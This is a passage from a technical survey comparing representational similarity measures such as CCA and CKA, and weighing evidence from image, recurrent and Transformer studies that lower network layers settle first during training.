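Nothing in the definition requires dot products. Any valid kernel, meaning a function that behaves like a dot product in some feature space, can fill the Gram matrix. The main alternative in this literature is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

k(a, b) = exp( −‖a − b‖² / 2σ² )

which is 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between examples, so that rescaling the whole layer does not change the score. At a fraction of 0.8, two examples at the median distance have a similarity of 0.46. At 0.4 they have 0.04, and at 0.2 only 0.000004, so the score then depends almost entirely on near neighbours.

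RBF CKA approaches linear CKA as the bandwidth σ grows. When σ is large, the kernel is close to 1 − ‖a − b‖²/2σ², and the squared distance expands into ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a·b. Centering removes the constant and every term that involves only one of the two examples. This leaves a·b/σ², and the normalization cancels the σ². *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (2026) gives the difference between the two scores as order 1/σ². Its rule of thumb is that near-linear behaviour begins when the bandwidth, in units of the median distance, is roughly the largest distance in the data divided by the median one. An RBF score thus adds information about local neighbourhoods only if the bandwidth is well below that ratio. Kornblith and colleagues found that the two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments and used the linear one by default, and most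 studies since have done the same.

### Matches weighted by variance

CCA and linear CKA look like unrelated procedures until both are written in terms of principal components. Let u₁, u₂, … be the unit-length patterns of activation across examples along the principal components of X, with variances λ₁, λ₂, …, and let v₁, v₂, … and μ₁, μ₂, … be the same for Y. For two layers with p components each, Kornblith and colleagues show that

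mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / p

linear CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / ( √Σᵢλᵢ² · √Σⱼμⱼ² )

CCA and CKA both add up the squared overlaps between components. CCA weights these squared overlaps equally, while CKA multiplies each one by the variances of its two components.

The difference can be enormous. Suppose a layer varies along two directions with variances 100 and 1 at both checkpoints. In one scenario the strong direction stays the same, and a new direction, uncorrelated with both old ones, replaces the weak one. In the other scenario the weak direction stays and the strong one is replaced. The table gives the scores, with PWCCA and linear regression for comparison. (The PWCCA values assume that each direction sits in a neuron of its own.)

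| Measure | Weight of strong direction to weak | Only the weak direction differs | Only the strong direction differs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean squared CCA | 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| PWCCA | 10 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Linear regression (share of variance explained) | 100 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Linear CKA | 10,000 to 1 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

The CKA values are 100²/(100² + 1²) and 1²/(100² + 1²). A direction with ten times the amplitude has 100 times the variance. The variance enters once from each checkpoint, so the direction gets 10,000 times the weight.

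The weighting is just as steep in real layers, which have more than two directions. The 100 directions from the previous section have singular values that fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and SVCCA's variance rule keeps 38 of them with equal weight. In linear CKA between two checkpoints with this spectrum and matching directions, the first direction contributes 92% of the score and the first two contribute 98%. A similarity-to-final curve based on CKA can therefore be almost flat near 1 while dozens of weaker directions are still changing, whereas the plain CCA mean has the opposite fault.

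CKA also falls when the directions match but their variances differ. If the two directions above stay the same and the variance of the weak one grows from 1 to 50, CCA remains at 1 and CKA drops to 0.90. The four-image example from the previous section combines both effects. Its strong direction has a correlation of 0.6 with the other checkpoint, and nearly all of X's variance is in one direction, while Y's is split equally between two. Linear CKA is 0.26, while the mean squared correlation is 0.68.

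Some evidence suggests that trained networks agree mainly on the large principal components, which CKA weights most heavily. Kornblith and colleagues applied the Gram matrix of one CIFAR-10 network to the principal components of another trained from different random initial weights. It acted much like the second network's own Gram matrix on the large components, but not on most of the smaller ones. In the layer just before the output, which has 64 neurons, the shared subspace had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

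### Does a stretched direction count as a change?

A linear next layer trained on squared error illustrates Kornblith and colleagues' argument from gradient descent. Along a principal component with variance λ, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. With variances of 100 and 1 and a learning rate of 0.005, the error halves at every step along the high-variance component but takes about 138 steps to halve along the low-variance one. If training stops early, the next layer may have learned almost nothing from the low-variance component, even though its information was available throughout.

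Rotating the inputs of a linear model does not change how fast it learns. For a nonlinear network whose initial weights are equally likely to point in any direction, applying a fixed rotation to the activations does not change the distribution of possible training runs, but applying an arbitrary linear map does. Gradient descent is therefore unaffected by rotations, which also leave CKA unchanged, but it is affected by stretching, which leaves CCA unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues add that distances between examples, which depend mostly on the large components, have been useful in practice, for example in transferring the style of one image to another.

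The opposing argument relies on Raghu and colleagues' point that the next layer can undo any invertible linear map. Such a map can make CKA very low. For example, if one of 100 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance grows to 32 times its amplitude, linear CKA between the earlier and later representations is 0.11. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that there are pairs of representations that compute the same function while their linear CKA tends to zero.

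Experiments by Csiszárik and colleagues support this side. They used model stitching, in which a small trained layer joins the lower part of one network to the upper part of another. A single affine map (a linear map plus a constant) could join image networks trained from different random starts, often with little loss of accuracy. In the worst case they report, where the networks were joined after the first convolutional layer of a ResNet-20, the joined network kept 80% of the second network's accuracy.

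They then stitched a trained network to itself. The joining layer started as the identity, and they trained it to lower the CKA between its output and the original activations while keeping the network accurate. CKA fell below 0.7, and accuracy hardly changed. For comparison, the average CKA between stitched activations from separately trained ResNets and the activations they replaced was 0.92. The upper layers' weights were fixed, so those layers could not adapt to the change, and some of the variation that CKA weights heavily therefore did not matter to them. But the joining layer was trained to find such a change, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces one.

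High variance is an imperfect guide to importance. When Csiszárik and colleagues restricted the stitching layer to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions, choosing those dimensions by their effect on the task gave better accuracy than choosing them to fit the activations. Weighting by variance also leaves a score vulnerable to strong noise, although it reduces the effect of weak noise. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives an extreme case by adding strong, task-irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations. If the clean representation has k dimensions and there are P examples, CKA falls to the order of √(k/P) or below, which is 0.1 for 10 dimensions and 1,000 examples.

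Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that the dispute is about whether a linear readout should be penalized for large weights. A linear readout is a weighted sum of neurons, fitted to reproduce a target value for each example. Harvey and colleagues find the best readout from each of the two representations, measure how well the two outputs agree, and average over random targets. If the readout is penalized for large weights, the normalized average is exactly linear CKA. If it is penalized only for the strength of its output, the result is the mean squared CCA correlation. A direction with variance 1 needs weights ten times as large as a direction with variance 100 to produce the same output, so a penalty on weights makes the readout rely more on the high-variance direction. The paper also describes an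 adjustable penalty that moves continuously from one measure to the other.

During training, gradient descent needs time to build large weights, and many training recipes penalize them directly. CKA is therefore better for assessing what later layers can readily learn from a layer at a given moment, while CCA is better for assessing whether the information is linearly available at all. Plotting both can be more informative than choosing one. A high CCA score with a low CKA score suggests that the layer's directions have stayed the same but their strengths have changed. A low CCA score with a high CKA score suggests that the strong directions have settled while weaker ones are still changing.

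### Matching layers across networks

Much of CKA's popularity comes from a test that Kornblith and colleagues call a sanity check. The test compares two networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. For each layer of the first network, a good measure should rate the layer in the same position in the second as the most similar. Kornblith and colleagues ran the test on every pairing of 10 small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, leaving out the final layer of class scores. They also ran it on 10 Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, each with 12 sublayers, reading the activations at four points within each sublayer. The table gives the percentage of correct matches.

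| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformers: after layer normalization | After learned scaling | After attention or feed-forward step | After residual connection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean CCA | 1.4 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA (mean squared) | 15.1 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
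| Linear regression | 45.4 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA (bandwidth 0.4) | 99.1 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |

On the convolutional networks, CKA does far better than the CCA-based measures, which score barely above chance or below it. Guessing among the nine layers would be right about 11% of the time. SVCCA's best result was 15.1%, and none of the other cut-offs that Kornblith and colleagues tried revealed the layer structure. Linear HSIC, which is CKA without the normalization, reached only 22.2%, so much of CKA's success comes from removing the overall size of the activations. RBF CKA also depends on the bandwidth, and its accuracy fell to 80.6% at a bandwidth of 0.2.

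On the Transformers, every measure did far better than the 8% expected from guessing, and mean squared CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points. Width probably explains much of the reversal. The Transformer sublayers are all equally wide, but the convolutional layers vary greatly in width. If grid positions count as neurons, the first layers have 16,384 columns and the last one compared has 64. Over 50,000 images, 16,384 columns of random numbers would explain about a third of the variance in any given direction, and 64 columns about 0.1%. A narrow layer could therefore score higher against a wide, unrelated layer than against its true counterpart. If so, the 1.4% for mean CCA mostly reflects differences in width between layers, which don't arise when a study follows one layer over time.

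The Transformer results also provide the clearest evidence that scale carries information. Between the first two reading points, the network multiplies each neuron by its own learned factor. CCA is invariant to this scaling, so its scores are identical before and after. Linear CKA's score improves from 78.6% to 95.6%, which requires the learned factors to differ between sublayers in a way that is consistent across separately trained networks.

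Passing the test shows that a measure responds to something that depends on a layer's position and persists across random initializations. But in a checkpoint study, the researcher already knows which layers correspond and wants to know how much each has changed, and when. The test uses only the ranking of scores, so a measure that gave every correct match 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98 would get a perfect result but be nearly useless for plotting change over training. The test also doesn't establish that a score of 0.8 means the same amount of change in an early layer as in a late one, and claims about which layer settles first depend on that comparison.

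Failing the test does not rule a measure out either. With enough examples, CCA may work well for comparing two checkpoints of one run, which have equal widths and a shared history. The test also assumes that separately trained networks learn corresponding layers at the same depth. This seems likely for small networks of one design, but it is one of the things researchers wanted to find out. A correct match does not show that two layers work in the same way. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) points out that CKA and related measures compare what linear readouts can extract, and were not designed to show that two systems share a mechanism.

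Two other experiments by Kornblith and colleagues come closer to a checkpoint comparison. In one, they made a convolutional network eight times as deep by repeating its layers, and found that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one under CKA. The accuracy of simple classifiers trained on each layer's activations also stopped improving less than halfway through the network. High CKA therefore corresponded to a lack of further progress, though across depth rather than training time. In the other experiment, they compared trained networks with untrained ones and found much lower CKA than between two trained networks. CKA can therefore distinguish the start of training from the end, but because the experiment covered only those two points, it doesn't show how well CKA tracks the changes in between.

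## Evidence that lower layers settle first in image and recurrent networks

The claim of bottom-up convergence began with two image networks that Raghu and colleagues trained on randomly shifted CIFAR-10 images. One was a plain convolutional network with four convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and an output layer, plus batch normalization and pooling. The other was a residual network with three groups of ten convolutional blocks. The SVCCA heatmaps described earlier come from these two networks.

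In both networks, the layers near the input resembled their final state before the higher layers did. Separate curves for each layer show the same order. Raghu and colleagues claim only that networks "broadly" converge this way, and note that the very top layers do not fit the pattern.

The residual network is weaker evidence than one might expect from its thirty blocks. The skip connections that caused the stripes in the heatmap add each block's input to its output, so neighbouring layers share most of their activations. Suppose the first layer and every block contribute equally strong, uncorrelated signals. The output of the ninth block is then a sum of ten signals, the output of the tenth is a sum of eleven, and the two correlate at 0.95. Their similarity-to-final curves would therefore be nearly the same regardless of the tenth block's weights.

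The heatmaps compare convolutional layers with themselves and with other layers. Raghu and colleagues recommend a different matrix shape for each kind of comparison, and the paper does not specify which shape produced the heatmaps. If grid positions were counted as neurons, the width problem could have inflated the scores of the layers near the input.

### Recurrent networks

Recurrent networks avoid this problem because their layers have no grid positions and each token of text gives a row. Raghu and colleagues trained a stack of LSTM layers on Penn Treebank and found that the lower layers again converged faster than the upper ones.

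Morcos and colleagues followed this up by training LSTMs on Penn Treebank and the larger WikiText-2, using public code with its default settings. They then used PWCCA to compare each layer throughout training with the same layer at the end. In shallow networks, the lower layers clearly settled first on both datasets. A deeper LSTM trained on WikiText-2 showed a similar pattern.

The deeper LSTM's curves look noticeably different with the plain mean, and Morcos and colleagues conclude that the weighted mean reveals the effect more accurately. This reasoning is partly circular, because showing the expected order is taken as evidence that the measure is better. Their test on artificial layers independently supports weighting, but only when the unimportant directions are weak. The safest reading is that the prominent directions of the deeper LSTM's lower layers settle first. Whether the layers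 as a whole do so depends on how much weight the faint directions are given.

### What the curves show by construction

Every similarity-to-final curve reaches 1 at the last checkpoint, even if the layer has not settled. Suppose a neuron's responses start near zero and each training step adds a small random change unrelated to the earlier ones. After t of T steps, the correlation between the neuron's current and final responses is about √(t/T). That is 0.5 a quarter of the way through training, 0.71 halfway through and 0.95 after 90% of the run.

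A layer of such neurons never settles, but it would seem to settle late when compared with a lower layer that levels off early. Training for twice as long would stretch its curve to twice the length, while a layer that had settled would follow its old curve and then stay near 1. A check that takes less computation is to use the halfway checkpoint as the reference and see whether the curve keeps its shape.

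Learning-rate schedules can mislead in a similar way. Many training recipes lower the learning rate late in the run, which makes every layer change less. Layers that were still fluctuating then settle together, whether or not they had finished learning.

Curves that start at different heights are also hard to compare. If one layer starts at a similarity of 0.8 and another at 0.2, and both close half of their remaining gap every epoch (one pass through the training data), the first reaches 0.9 after one epoch and the second after three. A plot of when each layer reaches 0.9 would show the first layer settling earlier, although both converge at the same rate.

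Comparing layers has a more basic problem. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) point out in *Are All Layers Created Equal?* that a layer's representation depends on all the layers beneath it. A higher layer's activations therefore change when a lower layer changes, even if the higher layer's own weights stay fixed. Unless changes cancel out, a layer's activations stop changing only once its own weights and all the weights below have stopped. The table shows this for a three-layer network.

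| Epoch when the weights of layers 1, 2 and 3 stop changing | Epoch when their activations stop changing |
| --- | --- |
| 10, 20, 30 | 10, 20, 30 |
| 20, 30, 10 | 20, 30, 30 |
| 30, 20, 10 | 30, 30, 30 |

In the last row, the weights settle from the top down, but the activations of all three layers settle together. Activations can't settle from the top down, whatever order the weights settle in, so the lack of a top-down order in the activations is not evidence for bottom-up learning.

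Similarity curves can show lower layers converging first even when the weights in all layers are learning at the same pace, because partial changes accumulate with depth. Suppose that at some checkpoint every layer's weights are equally close to their final values, and that each layer's remaining change multiplies the similarity by 0.95. Layer 1 then scores 0.95, layer 5 scores 0.77 and layer 10 scores 0.60. A gap between two layers would still be informative if researchers could observe the exact moment at which each layer stopped changing. In the first row, for example, layer 3 settles after layer 2 because its own weights settle later.

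The very top layers are an exception. A top layer can settle before the layers below it only if it absorbs their changes. A classifier's output layer may well do this, because training pushes its output towards the same labels whatever features the lower layers supply. If a network assigns a probability near 1 to "ship" for the same image at two checkpoints, its outputs for that image are nearly the same, even if its hidden layers have changed a lot. Raghu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

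### Resetting one layer at a time

Testing whether a higher layer's own weights learn late requires holding its input fixed. Zhang and colleagues did this while studying which layers matter to a trained network. They trained networks for 100 epochs and saved the weights after each epoch. They then replaced the weights of a single layer in the finished network with those from an earlier checkpoint and measured the test error without retraining. Because the layers below kept their final weights, the tested layer received the same input as in the finished network.

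The simplest network tested had three fully connected hidden layers of 256 neurons each and classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Resetting the first layer to its initial random weights severely reduced accuracy, while resetting any other layer this way did little harm. Giving any layer new random weights instead reduced the network to guessing, so the rest of the network had adapted to each layer's particular initial weights.

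VGG networks, which are deep convolutional networks without skip connections, gave a similar result on CIFAR-10. More of their layers were sensitive, but the sensitive ones were at the bottom and the robust ones at the top. In residual networks, the sensitive layers were spread over the whole depth. Residual networks consist of stages, most of which start by shrinking the image grid. Zhang and colleagues suggest treating each stage as a small network, with the sensitive layers near its start.

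The fully connected and VGG networks still performed well when a typical upper layer was reset to its initial weights, but not when the bottom layers were. Yet the activations of upper layers settle late in the SVCCA heatmaps. Much of that late change may therefore come from changes in the layers below, or may have little effect on accuracy. The resets cannot separate these two explanations, because Zhang and colleagues measured error and not activations.

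How far a layer's weights moved during training was a poor guide to how much the network depended on what that layer had learned. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), which applies the same test to agents trained by trial and error, describes the finding for image classifiers, where the later layers' weights tended to change a lot but the networks tolerated resetting them.

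When Zhang and colleagues reset all the upper layers of a fully connected network together, performance suffered badly. Resetting alternate layers worked much better, and with a suitable choice of layers they could reset about half at once. This suggests that the upper layers do learn something that matters, but that the final weights of the other layers can compensate when only one is reset.

How much they can make up depends on network size and task difficulty. The table gives test error in percent for four residual networks. The last two columns concern all residual blocks except the first in each stage.

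| Network and dataset | Fully trained | One block reset (average) | All these blocks fixed at initial weights throughout training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 |

On CIFAR-10, the largest network hardly needs these blocks to be trained. Removing them gives an error of 9.23%, about the same as leaving them at their random initial weights. On ImageNet, the smaller network loses almost ten percentage points of accuracy when the blocks stay fixed at their initial weights. The order of learning in large networks on CIFAR-10 may therefore be weak evidence about the order in networks that use their full capacity.

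Zhang and colleagues also found that training did not always move steadily towards the final state. In some ResNet-50s trained with batch normalization or weight decay, resetting a layer to its weights after one epoch hurt performance more than resetting it to its initial weights. On CIFAR-10, the weights after one epoch were also farther from the initial weights than the final ones were. They suggest that aggressive early learning pushed the weights away and that later training brought them partly back. A study that saved its first checkpoint after one epoch would miss the initial movement away from the starting weights.

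### Freezing layers during training

If lower layers finish first, there should be no need to keep training them. Raghu and colleagues used this idea in a method called Freeze Training, which stops updating the layers one after another from the bottom. In their convolutional network, each layer stops at a fraction of the total training time equal to its position divided by the number of layers. In a ten-layer network, the first layer would train for 10% of the run, the fifth for half and the tenth for all of it. Their residual network follows the same linear schedule but freezes whole blocks instead of single layers.

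Frozen layers must still process every input, so the method saves only the work of computing gradients and updating weights. In the ten-layer example, layers train for an average of 55% of the run. If every layer requires the same amount of computation, and the backward pass requires as much as the forward pass, total computation falls by about 22%.

Raghu and colleagues report that Freeze Training saved computation and improved accuracy on new images. They show this with curves averaged over ten runs, but do not state the size of either benefit. They compare the effect to early stopping, with a different stopping point for each layer.

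An accuracy gain fits poorly with the claim that inspired the method. If the lower layers had already finished training when they were frozen, freezing them would have made no difference. A gain suggests that further training would have made them worse. The experiment also did not test other orders, such as freezing from the top down, so the benefit might come from training fewer weights late in the run, regardless of layer.

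Freezing from the bottom up also saves computation, which partly explains why it is widely used. *Layer Freezing & Data Sieving* (2022) allows a layer to freeze only after every layer before it has frozen, because training can then skip the backward pass through the whole frozen part. If a middle layer froze first, gradients would still have to pass through it to reach the layers below.

Brock, Lim and colleagues (2017) proposed a similar method in *FreezeOut*, the same month the SVCCA paper appeared. They argued that early layers take up much of the computation, have few parameters and tend to learn simple features such as edges. Their method lowers each layer's learning rate smoothly to zero, starting with the first layer. In the settings they recommend, the first layer trains for about half the run, far longer than under Freeze Training's linear schedule.

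The results depended on the architecture. For DenseNets, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones, the method saved up to 20% of training time but reduced accuracy. The abstract reports a 3% loss in accuracy, but the paper's measurements show a relative increase in test error of up to 3%, which would raise an error of 25% to 25.75%. Wide residual networks became about 20% faster to train without losing accuracy. Brock and colleagues found that freezing layers in these networks worked better than simply training for fewer epochs, which is the right comparison for a method meant to save time.

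With VGG-16, freezing brought no improvement. Brock and colleagues suggest that skip connections may be an important part of what makes the method work. This fits the resetting experiments, where the bottom layers of VGG networks were the ones that most needed their training. But Raghu and colleagues reported a gain for a convolutional network that also had no skip connections, on the easier CIFAR-10 task. (Brock and colleagues tested VGG on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.)

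Later work kept the idea of freezing but moved away from fixed schedules. *SmartFRZ* (2024) criticizes earlier methods for needing a hand-chosen schedule, which does not carry over to other networks, or relying on rules of thumb that cannot guarantee good accuracy. It uses a small learned attention mechanism to choose which layers to freeze during training. *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) describes Egeria, a system that bases this decision on each layer's training progress. The paper also discusses storing the outputs of frozen layers so that training can skip their forward pass too. Random changes to the training images, like the shifts that Raghu and colleagues used, complicate this because the inputs change between epochs.

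These papers still accept that lower layers usually need less training. *Layer Freezing &amp; Data Sieving* adds evidence from sparse training, where most weights are zero. It found that both the representations and the pattern of which weights are in use converge faster in the front layers than in later ones. The inherited-change objection to the original curves can also be raised against the result for representations, but it is weaker against the result for weight patterns because a layer's pattern does not change automatically when the layers below it do.

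The success of Freeze Training does not prove that the frozen layers had finished learning, because a network can also train well with a layer frozen at its random initial weights. In *LCA*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) froze single layers of a ResNet-20 in this way and trained the rest on CIFAR-10. Freezing the first layer did not harm performance, and freezing the last layer improved both training and test loss over ten runs.

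### Do the lower layers' weights learn faster?

Before 2017, there was good reason to expect lower layers to settle last, because gradients can shrink as they pass down through a deep network, leaving the first layers with very small updates. *Layer-Specific Adaptive Learning Rates for Deep Networks* (2015) aimed to prevent this slow learning by giving each layer its own learning rate. On CIFAR-10, the method raised the accuracy of ordinary gradient descent from 68.8% to 70.1% after 5,000 iterations but made no difference after 60,000. This would be expected if some layers had been slow and later caught up, but the method adjusts every layer's learning rate, so the result does not show which layers had been slow.

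Many modern networks include normalization layers, which affect each layer's effective learning rate, roughly the size of its updates relative to its weights. *On the Weight Dynamics of Deep Normalized Networks* (2023) proves, for a mathematical model of such networks, that these rates become equal across layers under a constant learning rate, even when the gradients differ enormously at the start. A lasting difference in effective learning rate is therefore unlikely to explain bottom-up convergence in these networks. An early difference could still matter, and layers with equal effective learning rates could still converge at different speeds.

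In *Which Layer Is Learning Faster?*, Chen, Yuille and Zhou (2023) argue that lower layers learn faster than higher ones, an effect they call Layer Convergence Bias. They attribute it to flatter minima in lower layers, meaning that the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, rises more gently as those layers' weights move away from their best values. In their account, this makes the lower layers' gradients more stable and predictive, which allows faster training. This explanation does not rely on the activations that higher layers inherit from lower ones.

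Whether a flatter minimum speeds up learning depends on the learning rate. For a single weight w with loss hw²/2, where h is the curvature, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the weight's displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηh. With a learning rate of 0.5, the distance to the minimum halves at every step when the curvature is 1, but takes between six and seven steps to halve when the curvature is 3.8, because the weight overshoots each time. With a learning rate of 0.05, the sharper minimum is faster, and the distance halves in about 3.3 steps, compared with 13.5 for the flatter one.

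In this simple model, the flatter layer learns faster only if the shared learning rate is high enough to make the sharper one overshoot. This may well happen in practice. When Lan and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the average weight changed direction once every 6.7 iterations, and many of the oscillations seemed to be around local minima. Lowering the learning rate would be a useful test of this explanation, since it should weaken the bottom-up order if overshooting is the cause.

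Lan and colleagues also measured directly how much each layer contributed to learning. Their method, Loss Change Allocation, multiplies each weight's movement in a training step by the slope of the training loss along that weight:

L(θₜ₊₁) − L(θₜ) ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ Δθᵢ

Here L is the loss over the whole training set, gᵢ is its slope along weight i, and Δθᵢ is the change in that weight. A negative term means the change helped reduce the loss. A layer's contribution is the sum of its weights' terms. Because the loss is curved, Lan and colleagues combine slopes from several points along each step, which keeps the total error below 1%.

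In a three-layer network trained on MNIST, one study identified the 20 iterations in which each layer contributed most to learning each digit. On average, all three layers shared 9.4 of these 20 peak iterations per digit. Randomly shifting each layer's peaks by up to two iterations reduced the average to 0.4. Learning was therefore closely synchronized across layers at the scale of single iterations.

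This does not rule out a slower bottom-up order. Suppose two layers both learn at iterations 10, 20, 30 and 40. The amounts learned at those points are 8, 4, 2 and 1 in the first layer and 4, 4, 4 and 3 in the second. Their peaks coincide, but by iteration 20 the first layer has done 80% of its learning and the second only 53%.

The layers' total effects on the loss over the whole run show no simple order either. In the ResNet-20, the first and last layers increased the loss on balance, while all the others reduced it. Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer's updates lagged as the layers oscillated. When they trained it with less momentum, so that its updates relied on more recent gradients, it began to reduce the loss. Neighbouring layers then reduced the loss by less, and some began to increase it. A layer's share of the learning therefore depends on how the other layers train,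 so it is hard to assign each layer a learning speed of its own.

### Learning ordered by feature

Deep linear networks, which Saxe and colleagues analysed in 2013, show how training can have a clear order that is not an order of layers. These networks have no nonlinearity between layers, so their behaviour can be worked out exactly. Suppose such a network has two layers of weights and must learn several independent features of the data. For a feature of strength s, the first layer carries a weight a and the second a weight b, so the network's output for that feature has strength ab. Gradient descent on the squared error changes the two weights at these rates:

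da/dt = b(s − ab)  db/dt = a(s − ab)

If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, so neither layer learns before the other. The product u = ab grows at the rate 2u(s − u), so it rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears s. The network learns stronger features earlier. With u starting at 0.001, a feature of strength 4 is half-learned at time 1.04, and a feature of strength 1 at time 3.45.

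CKA can still make the two layers of this network appear to learn at different speeds. Suppose the data have only these two features, with equal input variance. At time 2, the network has learned the strong feature completely and the weak one to about 5%. Linear CKA with the final state is then 0.97 for the hidden layer and 0.998 for the output layer. The output layer appears to finish first, although both layers' weights have changed together throughout. The scores differ because the strong feature dominates the output more than it dominates the hidden layer. CCA gives 1 for both layers from the start, because an invertible linear map always relates each layer's activations to its final ones.

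The same example shows that a high CKA score can be misleading early in training. At about time 0.23, both features have reached only 0.2% of their final strength, but their ratio is already at its final value of 4 to 1. CKA ignores overall size, so both layers briefly score 1 before their scores fall again.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) finds that, under strict assumptions about the initial weights, classifiers with several hidden layers learn each class independently, along a similar S-shaped curve. As in the linear case, it is natural to describe training by which part of the task the network has learned, and learning each part may involve every layer at once.

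The order in which a network learns features can also match the order in which its layers settle. *Which Layer is Learning Faster?* reports that lower layers tend to learn the low-frequency components of the target function, which vary smoothly with the input, while higher layers usually learn the components that vary rapidly. Other research has found that networks learn low-frequency components first. Lower layers might therefore settle early because they carry the parts of the task that any layer would learn quickly, rather than because of their position in the network.

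## Language models across pretraining checkpoints

A network can learn the features of its data in a different order from the one in which its layers stabilize. Language is useful for studying the order in which features are learned because linguists already have labels for many of them. In *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2018) used those labels to determine when a recurrent language model learned different features during training. Later studies examined Transformers, several of which have public checkpoints from throughout pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict text.

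### Dating features with separately trained taggers

Saphra and Lopez trained a two-layer LSTM language model on 227 million tokens of Wikipedia for 50 epochs. They also trained several taggers, which were one-layer LSTMs that predicted a label for the next word instead of the word itself. Some taggers predicted parts of speech. Others predicted semantic tags, which distinguish, for example, the different functions of a comma. A topic tagger predicted which of 100 Wikipedia articles the word came from. After every epoch, Saphra and Lopez ran the language model and the fully trained taggers on the same text and computed SVCCA scores between their layers. If the language model has learned to represent parts of speech, its activations should resemble those of the part-of-speech tagger.

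Because the reference network lies outside the training run, these curves do not have to end at 1, as a similarity-to-final curve does. Interpreting them therefore requires a separate ceiling and floor. Saphra and Lopez set the ceiling by comparing the model with a second language model trained from different random weights, and the score never rose much above 0.64. They set the floor using taggers trained on randomly shuffled labels. Similarity to these taggers was still above zero, probably because the structure of the input text shapes a network's activations whatever the labels are.

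In the recurrent layers, the language model was most similar to the tagger for broad parts of speech, and this similarity appeared early in training. It was less similar to the semantic taggers. Similarity to the topic tagger was lowest and took longest to stabilise. Saphra and Lopez suggest that topic depends on content words, which the model learns to remember over longer stretches as training goes on.

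The comparison of part of speech with topic is well controlled because both sets of labels cover the same articles. The semantic labels came from another corpus, so a difference in subject matter could explain part of their lower scores. However, when the taggers labelled the current word instead of the next one, the closest match was a finer-grained part-of-speech tagger trained on the same corpus as the semantic taggers. The evidence on topic is weaker. The topic tagger's score rose during training but stayed below that of the tagger with shuffled topics, so the rise doesn't show that the model was learning topic in particular.

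Two of the layers at first became less similar to the taggers. The embedding layer, which gives each word the same vector in every context, began very similar to the taggers' embedding layers and steadily diverged from them. The first recurrent layer also lost similarity to every tagger but later regained it. Saphra and Lopez think the model first learns simple features that would help with any task on words, then replaces them with features specific to predicting text.

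Saphra and Lopez also plotted similarity-to-final curves and found that the first recurrent layer settled slightly after the second, the opposite of what Raghu and colleagues found in their LSTM. They attribute the difference to their much larger dataset, which gave the model plenty of training within the early epochs. The spacing of their checkpoints fits this explanation, because the model had already read 227 million tokens by the first checkpoint, and the curves would not show any bottom-up phase before then. The second layer also feeds the word predictions directly, so it may absorb changes from the first layer, as a classifier's output layer can. The reversal is small and comes from one model. Still, the model learned part of speech early and topic late within the same layer, so the order in which it learned these features did not depend on lower layers settling first.

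A more common way to find when a model learns a feature is to train a small classifier to predict the feature from the model's activations. Saphra and Lopez also tried this and found that the classifiers' accuracy hardly changed over the language model's training, although the model's loss and representations did. They concluded that such classifiers are ineffective for studying learning over time. The information may instead have been available from the first epoch, with the later changes involving other things. The classifiers also took days to run, while SVCCA took hours, because each checkpoint needed new classifiers.

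### The residual stream and the sublayers

In a Transformer, the researcher must decide what counts as a layer's activations. The model keeps a running vector for each token, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer updates the stream in two steps. An attention sublayer gathers information from other tokens and adds its output to the stream, and then an MLP (a small feed-forward network) processes each token separately and adds its own output:

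x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

A study can record the stream after a layer, which contains everything written so far, or only what one sublayer added. These can give very different scores. For example, a layer might add an uncorrelated update with variance 1 to a stream with variance 9 in every neuron. If the update changes completely between two checkpoints but the incoming stream stays the same, linear CKA is 0 for the update and 0.81 for the stream after it, given plenty of inputs. A curve from the stream can therefore make a layer look nearly settled when none of its own contribution has settled. Sublayer outputs avoid this problem, but CKA ignores their overall size, so a sublayer that barely affects the stream can get the same score as one that dominates it.

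In *Tending Towards Stability*, Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) studied five models from Pythia, a suite of Transformers that were all trained for 143,000 steps on the same data in the same order. They ran the last training batch through checkpoints from across the whole run, including step 0 and every power of two from 1 to 512, and used linear CKA to compare each sublayer's output with its output at the final checkpoint.

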